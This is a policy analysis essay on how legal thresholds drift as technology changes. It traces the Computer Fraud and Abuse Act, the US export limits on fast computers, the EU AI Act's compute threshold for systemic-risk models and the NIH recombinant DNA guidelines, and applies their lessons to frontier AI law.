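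Prosecutors took the law furthest from hacking in the case of Lori Drew, who was involved in creating a fake MySpace profile used to deceive a 13-year-old girl. The girl later killed herself. Prosecutors argued that Drew had accessed MySpace's computers illegally by breaking its terms of service. A lawyer quoted in TeachPrivacy's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* defended the charges as fitting the facts neatly, though he said they might be the Act's first use against cyberbullying. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors, but in *United States v. Drew*, Judge Wu threw out the verdict in 2009 because the prosecution's reading made the law unconstitutionally vague.

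Kerr imagined a website whose terms forbid anyone to visit it. If breaking a site's terms is a crime, everyone who knowingly ignores that rule commits a federal offense. Academic researchers who wanted to test websites for discrimination worried that this reading would make their work a crime. They challenged the law in *Sandvig v. Sessions*, and a judge allowed one of their claims to proceed.

Some courts read the law more narrowly. In *United States v. Nosal* (2012), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, held that people exceed authorized access only when they get around a technological barrier. Until the Supreme Court intervened, the same conduct could be a federal crime in Florida but not in California.

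### What *Van Buren* narrowed

The Supreme Court settled much of the dispute in 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, had searched a license plate database for money. He had permission to use the database, but only for police work. The Congressional Research Service's *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) reports that the Court ruled 6–3, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, that he had not violated the Act.

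Much of the argument was about the word "so" in "not entitled so to obtain." The government said that Van Buren was not entitled to obtain the information in those circumstances. The majority thought "so" referred to the access he already had, according to Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA*. On that reading, the question is whether he could use his access to get the information at all. Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down inquiry." If a person is allowed into a database, the gate is up, and entering with a bad motive is not a crime under this clause.

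The majority also worried that the government's reading would criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity" (quoted in Akin Gump's *Landmark Supreme Court Decision on Federal Anti-Hacking Law*). The government replied that its charging policy would prevent abuses, but the majority did not accept prosecutors' restraint as a substitute for limits in the law.

The Court did not define what counts as a gate. Kerr had urged it to require a technological barrier, such as a password, but as ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* notes, Barrett did not decide whether a contract could be enough. Kerr's example of a website that nobody may visit is therefore still a hard case.

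In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which means looking for flaws to get them fixed. Reactions were mixed, and the Federalist Society's *Recent DOJ Policy for Charging Cases under the Computer Fraud and Abuse* (2022) records a debate about the change that included Kerr. The policy does not bind private plaintiffs, and a later attorney general can withdraw it.

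*Van Buren* narrowed the conduct that counts as a crime, but neither the ruling nor the policy reversed Congress's amendments to the definition of "protected computer," which still covers almost any computer. Courts can correct interpretations that stray from the text, but they have little reason to narrow a definition that Congress deliberately broadened.

### Did Congress mean to do it?

The best defense of the Act's growth is that Congress was responding to the spread of computers. The 1986 committee said that the country had gone from about 5,000 desktop computers in 1978 to nearly 5 million. By 1996, transport, power and telephone networks depended on computers, and a 16-year-old in Britain had broken into a US Air Force laboratory. Long before ransomware became common, the 1996 committee described hackers encrypting a database and demanding money for the key, and Congress added an offense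 of computer extortion. A law confined to the original three offenses would have missed some of the most harmful uses of computers.

This defense works well for the expansion of covered computers. Congress voted for each amendment, and the committees explained which gaps they wanted to close. It also works for some cases against insiders. The 1996 report referred to people who "abuse their authority to use" a computer, and government auditors had told Congress in 1993 that insiders were selling information from a national crime database. Rodriguez's conviction may have been close to what the committee wanted.

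This defense does not explain the Drew prosecution. Neither committee report suggests that breaking a website's rules should be a federal crime, and the 1986 committee repeatedly tried to keep minor misconduct out of the law. The defense also does not fully explain the growth of the "protected computer" category, because part of that growth came from the spread of the internet while the wording stayed the same.

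The law's reach also grew much faster than its use, at least at first. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 1996 that courts convicted fewer than 50 people a year of computer crimes under existing law, and did not expect the new amendments to add many more convictions.

### What better drafting could have prevented

In 2013, Kerr proposed dropping "exceeds authorized access" and defining the crime as circumventing technological access barriers without the owner's permission. If Congress had done that in 1986, most of the law's expansion through interpretation would probably not have happened. Rodriguez and Drew would have had strong defenses, and employers would have had to bring many of their claims under state law.

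Better definitions would not have stopped the amendments. The committee put its commitment to a "compelling Federal interest" in a report, but even a purpose clause in the statute could not have bound a later Congress. Regular reviews might not have helped either, because Congress returned to the law repeatedly and usually made it broader.

The history of "protected computer" shows the risk of defining a frontier AI law's scope by a feature of new technology. Interstate use once distinguished some computers from others, but the internet made it common. Training with more than 10^26 operations could become common in the same way.

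The history also suggests that a vague phrase becomes more dangerous when legislators remove the limits around it. "Exceeds authorized access" mattered less when the offense of obtaining information covered only financial and credit records. Once it covered information on almost any computer, the phrase became the main limit on the crime. SB 53's "meaningful human oversight" now applies only alongside a compute threshold and a high bar for harm. If California lowers either one, legislators should define the phrase more precisely at the same time. Courts may be less willing to narrow it than they were with the anti-hacking law, because judges are especially wary of vagueness in criminal statutes, and SB 53 is a civil law whose text calls for a liberal reading.

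## US export thresholds for fast computers

In the 1990s, the US government required companies to get a license to export computers above a set speed to certain countries. Presidents kept raising the limit as ordinary computers got faster. This rule is the closest precedent for the compute thresholds in frontier AI laws. One important difference is that the export limit applied to the speed of a single machine, while an AI threshold applies to the total number of operations in a training run, however many machines share the work.

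### Why speed mattered

The US government wanted to keep other countries from using American computers to build better weapons. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a report for Congress, explains that a country that has already tested nuclear weapons can use data from those tests to simulate explosions, so it needs fewer new tests and can hide its progress. Before the 1990s, export controls were fairly simple because only a few supercomputers existed and US firms made almost all of them.

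Officials rated computers in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The rating came from a formula applied to the machine's design, so it did not show how fast the machine would do any particular job. In 1992 the Commerce Department required a license to export computers rated above 195 MTOPS, and in 1994 it raised the threshold to 1,500.

In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, faced no license requirement, while Iran, Iraq and Libya, in tier 4, could buy essentially nothing. Most of the argument was about tier 3, which included China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could get machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a license, but military buyers only up to 2,000.

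The two limits worked only if sellers knew who their customers were. Russia reportedly evaded the controls to get 16 IBM computers for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and a Sun Microsystems machine turned up at a Chinese military research institute.

### Notice and a waiting period

In April 1997 the Wisconsin Project, a group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons, asked Congress to require a license for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to tier 3. The House approved the requirement and the Senate rejected it, both by large margins. The two chambers compromised on advance notice, which became part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 1998. The Wisconsin Project's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* reports that the computer industry and the administration both fought the provision. William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, predicted that its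 "absurdity" would soon become obvious as computers improved.

Under the act, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before shipping a computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. The department then had 24 hours to pass the notice to the Defense, Energy and State departments and the arms control agency. If any of them objected within ten days, the exporter had to apply for a license. Otherwise the sale could go ahead, and the exporter had to report the details within 30 days of shipping, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *Exports of High Performance Computers Under License Exception CTP* (1998). The government also had to check on each machine after delivery.

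The president could change the 2,000 figure, but only after sending Congress a justification and waiting 180 days. The administration had wanted a wait of 30 to 60 days. The president could, however, raise the separate license limits immediately. In October 2000 Congress shortened the wait to 60 days, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4604*. The next increase went to Congress on January 19, 2001, and the new notice level took effect on March 20, according to the Commerce Department page *High Performance Computer Export*.

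### How a desktop chip reached the limit

Ordinary computers reached the 2,000 MTOPS limit in less than two years. *Export Controls* (1999), by GAO, the office that audits the executive branch for Congress, lists the estimated speeds of chips on sale that October. It puts a single AMD Athlon at 2,130 MTOPS and a single Motorola G4 at 2,469. Apple was selling the G4 in desktop computers, so exporting a desktop computer could now require notice to four government departments and agencies.

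President Clinton announced in July 1999 that the notice level would rise to 6,500 MTOPS, but the waiting period delayed the change until January 2000. By August 2000, officials expected a single chip of 6,100 MTOPS, only 400 below the new level, to be on sale that fall.

The number of machines affected also grew, without any change to the law. Reinsch had told Congress in April 1997 that companies were exporting about two computers a week that the notice rule would cover. From November 1997 to August 1999, the government approved 4,092 exports above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3, or about 44 a week. Part of the difference may come from counting, since the later figure includes processor upgrades and some sales that never went ahead. Only 141 of those exports, or 3.4%, required a license, which indicated that the buyer might have military connections.

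### Seven increases, then a new measure

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) counts seven revisions of the license limit from 1993 to January 2002, which together raised it almost a thousandfold. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) records several intermediate steps. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with a different measure. The license limits below are for civilian buyers in tier 3, except the first two, which predate the tiers.

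| Announced | License needed above (MTOPS) | Notice needed above (MTOPS) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | No notice rule | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| 1994 | 1,500 | No notice rule | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000, from February 1998 | GAO; Bureau of Export Administration |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500, from January 2000 | GAO |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500, from August 2000 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
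| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000, from February 2001 | GAO |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000, from March 2001 | McLoughlin and Fergusson; *High Performance Computer Export* |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000, from March 2002 | McLoughlin and Fergusson |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | 0.75 weighted teraflops | Bureau of Industry and Security |

In March 2001 the notice level rose to match the license limit, so every sale the notice rule covered already needed a license. Presidents had made Congress's main addition of 1997 redundant by using their power to update the notice level. In 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repealing the act's computer provisions.

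Officials did not keep every number up to date. One regulation exempted computers of 500 MTOPS or less from a special review procedure when national security controls began at 260. Once those controls began at 2,000, every controlled computer exceeded the exemption limit and became subject to the procedure. The Bureau of Industry and Security admitted in 2006 that the figure had been "repeatedly overlooked." Congress made a similar mistake in a 1997 act that fixed 2,000 MTOPS as the level for checks after delivery. It had to amend the act in 1999 so that this level would rise with the other threshold.

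### Justifications that did not justify

The act required the president to cover three subjects when raising the notice level: whether other countries could supply computers of that speed, all the military uses of such machines, and how those uses would affect national security. GAO reviewed all six justifications from July 1999 to February 2006 and found each inadequate.

The US government's first justification for raising the export threshold left out national security and discussed the economic importance of the US computer industry. It also called computers "widely available" and "uncontrollable" without defining either term. The August 2000 justification covered 22 military uses, although a study sponsored by government departments had identified 172 for computers up to the new limit.

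The January 2002 increase began with a letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. Companies told defense officials that servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers early that year, and the president's report named ten firms as producers. GAO called the firms and found that in May 2002 only Unisys was making one. The Commerce Department had not formally studied foreign supply because, its officials said, industry had made its case informally.

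The administration reasonably replied that the US military depended on a world-leading computer industry. But by then the license requirement put little burden on that industry. In 2001 the Commerce Department received 16 applications to export computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and it approved all but one.

The act gave Congress information but no vote on the new limit, and even an inadequate report started the waiting period. In 2002, GAO suggested that Congress require full compliance before any further change, which was the kind of "fire alarm" that McCubbins and colleagues described. GAO lists the suggestion as closed and not implemented.

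### Clusters and a metric written into law

The controls also had a gap that raising the limit could not close, because anyone could link many slower, uncontrolled computers into a cluster. By May 1999 people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from ordinary parts, two and a half times the limit the president set the following year. One of the clusters GAO pictures was at a research center in India, a tier 3 country. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned in an analysis that ignoring clusters gave "a false sense of security."

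In 2000, GAO said that clusters made the controls ineffective, but in 2002 it objected to a higher limit partly because countries found clusters hard to use. These arguments are consistent only if the controls were meant to slow other countries down. A cluster without a vendor's software took a great deal of manual work, so a ready-made machine was still worth having. The State Department disagreed, saying that clusters had made fast computers impossible to control effectively.

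MTOPS was a poor measure even for single machines. It depended heavily on a chip's clock speed and largely ignored how fast data moved around the computer. A 1995 study for the Commerce and Defense departments called it a poor basis for export controls, but the government did not replace it for more than ten years, partly because Congress had written it into the 1997 act. The Commerce Department said in 2002 that replacing it would require a change in the statute. In 2006 the department replaced the measure by regulation anyway, after a report to Congress under the same act.

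The new measure counts a narrower class of calculations and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector computers, the specialized machines that most concerned the government, or by 0.3 for other designs. A vector computer reached the limit of 0.75 at about 0.83 trillion operations per second, while other designs reached it at 2.5 trillion. This let the government relax controls on common machines without relaxing them on vector computers. California's expert group wanted policymakers to be able to replace an AI threshold's metric in the same way.

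### The same pattern in encryption

Export limits on encryption followed a similar path. In the early 1990s companies could easily export mass-market software only if its secret keys were 40 bits or shorter. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a longer key takes longer to guess. In 1996 the government allowed 56-bit keys for companies that promised to develop a way for officials to recover them, and in 1998 it dropped that condition. By then the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, had built a machine that broke a 56-bit key in less than three days. In January 2000 the government largely stopped limiting key length in retail products.

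The old export limit on encryption did lasting harm. Software makers had added weaker encryption modes to their products to comply with it, and many kept those modes after the rules changed. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still force some browsers and websites to use them.

### What updating achieved

Updating the limit kept the computer controls from spreading to everyone. New desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, at least 30 times the 1992 limit of 195. If the limit had stayed there, sellers would have needed licenses to export ordinary office equipment. Because of the 180-day wait, exporters had to file needless notices for some months, but the Commerce Department estimated that each took less than an hour to fill in.

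The larger problem was that the limit stopped reflecting how dangerous the computers were. The act allowed presidents to set any new level, but they only raised it, and most of the organized pressure came from companies that wanted to sell more. Defense officials told GAO that the administration had based the 190,000 MTOPS limit on the market and on what it thought it could control. Computers at or below that speed met 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. A 2001 Energy Department report had concluded that even 10,000 MTOPS of effective performance would be significantly useful to China's nuclear weapons designers. Perhaps nobody could have kept such machines from China by then, but the government never properly tested that assumption.

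Compute thresholds for AI can also become outdated. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that they will have to change as hardware and algorithms improve, and that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do. The European Commission can already amend the EU's threshold. Clusters are a problem for AI chip export controls too. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that current controls alone cannot stop a buyer from combining weaker chips. A training-compute threshold avoids that particular gap because it counts operations across all the machines.

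*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) is more optimistic. It calls technical thresholds imperfect but feasible, and argues that regulators probably need to govern only the moving frontier, because developers with the most computing power will stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against the dangers of older ones. This argument depends on defenses improving as the frontier moves. Under the export controls, a 10,000 MTOPS computer remained just as useful to a weapons designer after faster ones appeared, so raising the limit was safe only if defenses had improved in the meantime. The president's reports to Congress never showed any such improvement.

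## The EU AI Act's adjustable compute threshold

The EU's AI Act also relies on a compute threshold, but unlike California's SB 53, it lets the regulator change the number without a new law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can do this as long as neither the European Parliament nor the Council, which represents national governments, objects. The Commission must update the threshold when technology makes it necessary. National governments and outside experts have been asking for an update since 2025, but in the summer of 2026 the threshold was still the 10^25 operations that negotiators chose in 2023.

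### Who belongs in the upper tier

The Act requires all providers, its term for companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, to document their models and have a copyright policy. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set an indicative threshold for the lower tier. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model above that threshold does not count if it can do only one narrow job, such as transcribing speech.

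The upper tier depends on capability. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models on record. Nobody can measure these before a model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a stand-in. Under the current text on the Commission's *Article 51* page, the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

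The Act ties a fixed number of operations to a definition that changes as the most advanced models improve. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations was among the most advanced in 2023. A new model trained with that much compute in 2026 probably isn't, but the law still presumes that it is.

A provider can rebut the presumption that its model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 52* page, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model crosses the threshold, or after it learns that the model will. It can include evidence that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) reports that the argument has to rest on what the model can do. The word "exceptionally" suggests that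 legislators expected few such cases. As frontier models advance, though, most providers just above the threshold could make the same argument, and officials would have to decide each case separately.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces the criteria, which include the model's number of parameters, training data, compute, types of input and output, and reach. Under the annex, a model's reach is presumed to give it a high impact once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. A provider that disagrees with a designation must wait six months before asking the Commission to reassess it, and must give new reasons.

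Reach is weak evidence of whether a model could help someone build a weapon. A popular chatbot of modest ability could easily meet that criterion, so the annex lets the Commission extend coverage to models well behind the frontier. The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published a study of this alternative to compute, *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025).

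The thousands of companies that fine-tune someone else's large model raise a separate problem. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider only if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model trained with 6 × 10^25 operations, that means more than 2 × 10^25 operations of additional training, which very few companies would attempt. A ratio has an advantage over a fixed number because the limit rises as models are trained with more compute. But a company that can't find out how much compute the original model took must use a third of the relevant threshold instead, and that fallback will become outdated along with the threshold.

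### How the Commission can change the number

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect advances in the state of the art, such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. It can also add benchmarks and other indicators. The Commission makes these changes through delegated acts, which are rules it adopts using power given to it by the legislature.

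According to the European Commission's *Article 97* page, the Commission consults experts from each member state before adopting a delegated act. Once it adopts the act, it notifies Parliament and the Council at the same time, and they have three months to object. Either institution can extend that period by three months, and an objection from either one blocks the act. Under the EU treaties, Parliament needs a majority of all its members to object, and the Council needs a qualified majority of governments.

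Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, although any threshold already in force would remain. The power runs for five years from August 1, 2024, then renews automatically for another five unless either institution opposes the renewal at least three months before the first period ends. Under a sunset clause, by contrast, the power would expire unless lawmakers acted to renew it.

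The veto makes the EU procedure stricter than the one for American computer exports, where Congress received the president's justification for a higher limit but had no vote on it. An EU regulator could not lower the threshold to bring hundreds of small companies into the upper tier if either the European Parliament or the Council objected.

However, the veto can only block changes, and the procedure sets no deadline for the Commission to make one. The Act does schedule reviews, which are listed on the European Commission's *Article 112* page. Every year the Commission must reconsider the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses. By August 2028 it must examine whether the AI Office, the Commission unit that supervises general-purpose models, has enough powers and resources. It must also carry out a general review of the Act by August 2029 and assess enforcement by August 2031. The general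 review could cover the compute threshold, but Article 112 does not mention the threshold.

The AI Act sets no deadline for the Commission to update the compute threshold, which makes inaction hard to challenge. An earlier EU law required the Commission to adopt criteria for hormone-disrupting chemicals by December 2013. The Commission missed the date, Sweden sued, and the EU's General Court ruled in *Sweden v Commission* (2015) that the Commission had broken the law. A government that sued over the compute threshold would first have to prove that an update had become "necessary." California's SB 53, by contrast, sets a yearly date for its review but gives the reviewer no power to change anything.

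### What happened to the update

By the summer of 2025, the Commission was planning to update the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that it would brief national governments in September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on local firms. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and other experts also supported a revision.

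The work then slowed. In February 2026, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) described an internal note that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities but moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down the list. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission still had not committed to changing it. The official text of July 27, 2026, kept the threshold at 10^25, and the Commission does not appear to have published a draft delegated act on the subject since. The secondary rules it did draft that year cover how officials evaluate models and run proceedings that can end in fines, according to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure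 rules*.

Legislators did not change the compute threshold themselves when they passed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect on July 27, 2026. The text, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), does not change Articles 51, 52 and 112 or Annex XIII. Providers already in the upper tier stayed there, with the same basic duties.

The Omnibus did change how these companies are supervised. The AI Office gained exclusive authority over most applications that a provider builds on its own model, along with the power to inspect premises and fine companies, and it may now run a regulatory sandbox. The Commission lost the option of giving a code of practice general validity across the EU. The existing code, which companies sign voluntarily, spells out the upper-tier duties. The law's coverage, however, kept growing only because training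 runs grew.

An outdated threshold began to matter more on August 2, 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the upper-tier duties. It can now demand access to a model, fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have the model withdrawn (European Commission, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*). Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to August 24. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff that summer (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so each unremarkable model above the threshold leaves them less time for the dangerous ones.

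### How many models will cross the threshold

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives the most detailed forecast. It assumes that the total computing power available for AI will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate is a weighted average of two estimates, 3.4 and 6.3, and the paper acknowledges that the weights are subjective. It assigns 40% of the total to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

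Next they divided the training compute among models of different sizes. The split was fairly regular from 2017 to 2023. Roughly 90% of compute went to models at least a tenth the size of the year's largest, and most of the rest went to models between a hundredth and a tenth of its size. They let the largest model's share of the total vary, mostly between 5% and 50%, because a smaller share allows more models of similar size. They ran the simulation 1,000 times and counted how many models crossed each threshold.

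The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% ranges in brackets. The first two columns are running totals, and the last counts only that year's releases.

| End of year | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Within a factor of ten of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 14 (7–25) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 15 (6–29) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 16 (7–31) |
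| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 15 (7–35) |

When Kumar and Manning applied the method to 2020 through 2023, the real counts fell inside their ranges, but they had used the same years to build the method, which makes this a weaker test. Their database also includes only notable models, such as heavily cited or expensive ones, which lowers the medians. On the other hand, they count some models that the AI Act will not cover because they will never go on sale in Europe.

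The forecast is hard to check against what has happened. Kumar and Manning cite a count by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, of about 30 models above 10^25 operations in April 2025. CSIS, also citing Epoch, gives only about 18 for May 2026, three of them above 10^26. The number of models ever trained cannot fall, so the two figures must come from different selections of the data. The three largest models on the later list, Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5, all came out in the first seven months of 2025, and the list almost certainly omits newer ones whose developers have not disclosed their compute. The Commission should have the best information, because providers have to notify it. Article 52 also requires it to publish a list of the models in the upper tier.

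### How fast a fixed number falls behind

Kumar and Manning cite an estimate by Epoch that the compute used to train leading models has grown by a factor of four to five each year over the past decade. If a legislature set its threshold at the size of the largest training run, and the largest run then grew by a factor of 4.5 each year, it would be 4.5 times the threshold after one year, about 20 times after two years, and about 91 times after three.

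If the largest training run grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows tenfold in log 10 ÷ log *g* years. That is about 18 months if *g* is 4.5, 20 months if it is 4, and 17 months if it is 5. At the 4.5 rate, a regulator that wanted to cover only models within a factor of ten of the largest would have to multiply its threshold by ten about every 18 months.

The EU's procedure could keep up with that, but not easily. The largest run would grow by almost half during the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object, and would more than double if either took the full six months. The Commission would have to set the threshold according to where it expects the frontier to be when the delegated act takes effect, and the forecast's wide ranges show how uncertain that is. Growth also may not continue at this rate. By Kumar and Manning's figures, the largest model released in 2024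 used slightly less compute than the largest of 2023.

Legislators could avoid repeated updates by writing a formula for the threshold into the law. Kumar and Manning describe a "frontier-connected" threshold, under which a regulator would measure the largest existing training run and, for the next three months, cover every new model that used at least a tenth as much compute. Their median forecast is that this would cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. The fixed threshold of 10^25 would cover about 48 in 2028 alone, a large difference for a regulator with 36 evaluators.

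A relative threshold is a strong safeguard against coverage growth, but it has drawbacks. One company's decision could change the duties of all the others. If the largest training run is 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26. If a laboratory then trains a model with 5 × 10^27, the threshold rises to 5 × 10^26 at the next measurement, and a rival planning a run of 2 × 10^26 no longer has any upper-tier duties, even though its model would be no safer than before. The rival also could not be sure of its status a year in advance, and the regulator would need to know the size of training runs, which companies often keep secret.

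Kumar and Manning say the choice of threshold depends on whether danger comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier. As with the export limits on computers, the absolute amount seems the better guide to whether a model could help with weapons, while a relative threshold suits dangers that defenders with newer models can counter, such as some cyberattacks.

### Capable models below the threshold

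Either kind of threshold fails if compute stops being a guide to capability, and it is already only a rough one. The Act's preamble calls compute "one of the relevant approximations," and Kumar and Manning, like many others, defend it only as a first filter.

Better training methods make the compute threshold a weaker filter every year, as the Reason Foundation warned about California's law. An early example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. It has 37 billion parameters active at a time and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, a reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best public model at the time. The extra training probably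 didn't bring the total to 10^25, so the law's presumption didn't apply to R1, even though it was one of the most capable models in the world.

Distillation can shrink the measured total further. The preamble counts compute used to generate synthetic data, so the compute a large model uses to produce examples for a small one should count toward the small model's total. The preamble does not mention the compute used to train the large model, which is usually far greater. The 2025 guidelines close part of this gap. According to Technology's Legal Edge, a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the model it came from did, so it keeps at least the lower tier of duties.

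Compute that a model uses after release is harder to deal with, because the Act counts only compute used before deployment. A developer can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, or by running many copies together, without adding to the total. Any rule based on training compute has this problem, and changing the threshold does not solve it.

The EU handles all of these cases through designation. California considered and dropped an alternative that left such additions to the legislature, which CSIS calls longer but more democratic. Designation would have let the Commission put a model like R1 in the upper tier under the existing law. But officials have to notice such a model, test it and defend their decision, whereas the compute presumption applies automatically.

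This makes the French and German request for a higher threshold riskier than it looks. Raising the number to 10^26 would exempt many unremarkable models and let the AI Office concentrate on the rest. But every capable model between 10^25 and 10^26 would then be covered only if it were designated, and the Commission postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria in February 2026.

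## How revision loosened the recombinant DNA guidelines

Safety rules can loosen over time, as those for genetic engineering did. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, issued strict guidelines for work with recombinant DNA. By 1982 it had exempted most of that work.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of genetic material, often from different species. They usually put the result into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply and can make products such as human insulin.

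### Asilomar and the first guidelines

*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) traces the controversy to an experiment that Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing in 1971. Berg wanted to combine bacterial genes with SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, called to object that the work involved a bacterium that lives in the human gut.

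In 1974 a National Academy of Sciences panel asked researchers to postpone certain experiments until someone had assessed the risks, and researchers complied. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They agreed to resume work under precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and to keep postponing the most worrying ones. The risks were hypothetical, since nobody had shown that the research had harmed anyone.

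NIH turned this scheme into guidelines, issued on June 23, 1976. They set four levels of physical containment, from P1, an ordinary laboratory whose staff followed good working habits, to P4, a sealed facility with airlocks. They also set three levels of biological containment, which meant using bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. The lowest level allowed K-12, the standard laboratory strain of the gut bacterium E. coli. The higher levels required weakened strains, which Time's *Doomsday* described as so disabled that they could live only in a test tube. Researchers could partly trade one kind of containment for the other. To copy primate DNA in bacteria, for example, they needed either a P4 laboratory and a weakened strain, or a P3 laboratory and a weakened strain that had also passed tests in animals. The guidelines banned some work, including the deliberate release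 of altered organisms.

The guidelines were binding only on researchers with NIH funding. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982), a briefing for Congress, reports that other federal agencies soon required the researchers they funded to comply, and that most companies complied voluntarily.

### Two years to make the first revision

NIH promised to revise the guidelines often but set out no procedure for doing so. Fredrickson, then the director of NIH, thought they needed revision within six months, but they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years, as he put it in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*. He regretted that the molecular biologists who drafted the guidelines had not consulted more experts on infection, who knew how unlikely K-12 was to turn into an epidemic germ.

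The NIH advisory committee that had drafted the guidelines began revising them in January 1977. It published a draft in September and defended it at a two-day hearing in December. Specialists in viruses and plant diseases then asked for changes, and NIH's parent department examined the draft closely. NIH published another version in July 1978, and the department held another hearing and received 170 letters. The revised guidelines took effect on January 2, 1979.

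The revised guidelines added a procedure for making further changes. NIH had to publish any proposed change at least 30 days before an advisory committee meeting, the committee discussed it in public, and the NIH director made the final decision. The government also added 14 members to the committee, six of whom were not biologists.

This procedure made change faster, although McCubbins and colleagues expected procedures like it to slow an agency down. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served on the committee, offers a reason in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. Without an agreed way to revise the guidelines, he writes, any proposal to change them may have looked like an attempt to violate them. He thinks this was probably a bigger problem in those years than the strictness of the original rules.

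### What NIH relaxed, and what it kept

The 1979 guidelines exempted many experiments that the committee had come to consider harmless. They also reduced containment for others, including much of the work with K-12, the E. coli strain used in about 80% of all recombinant DNA studies. In January 1980, NIH lowered physical containment for more K-12 experiments and let many researchers notify a local safety committee instead of NIH. That November, it relaxed the rules for other host organisms.

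By April 1981, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, researchers could do an estimated 80 to 85% of experiments at the lowest containment levels, and 97% did not need NIH's approval. In July NIH exempted research with K-12 and a few other hosts from the guidelines.

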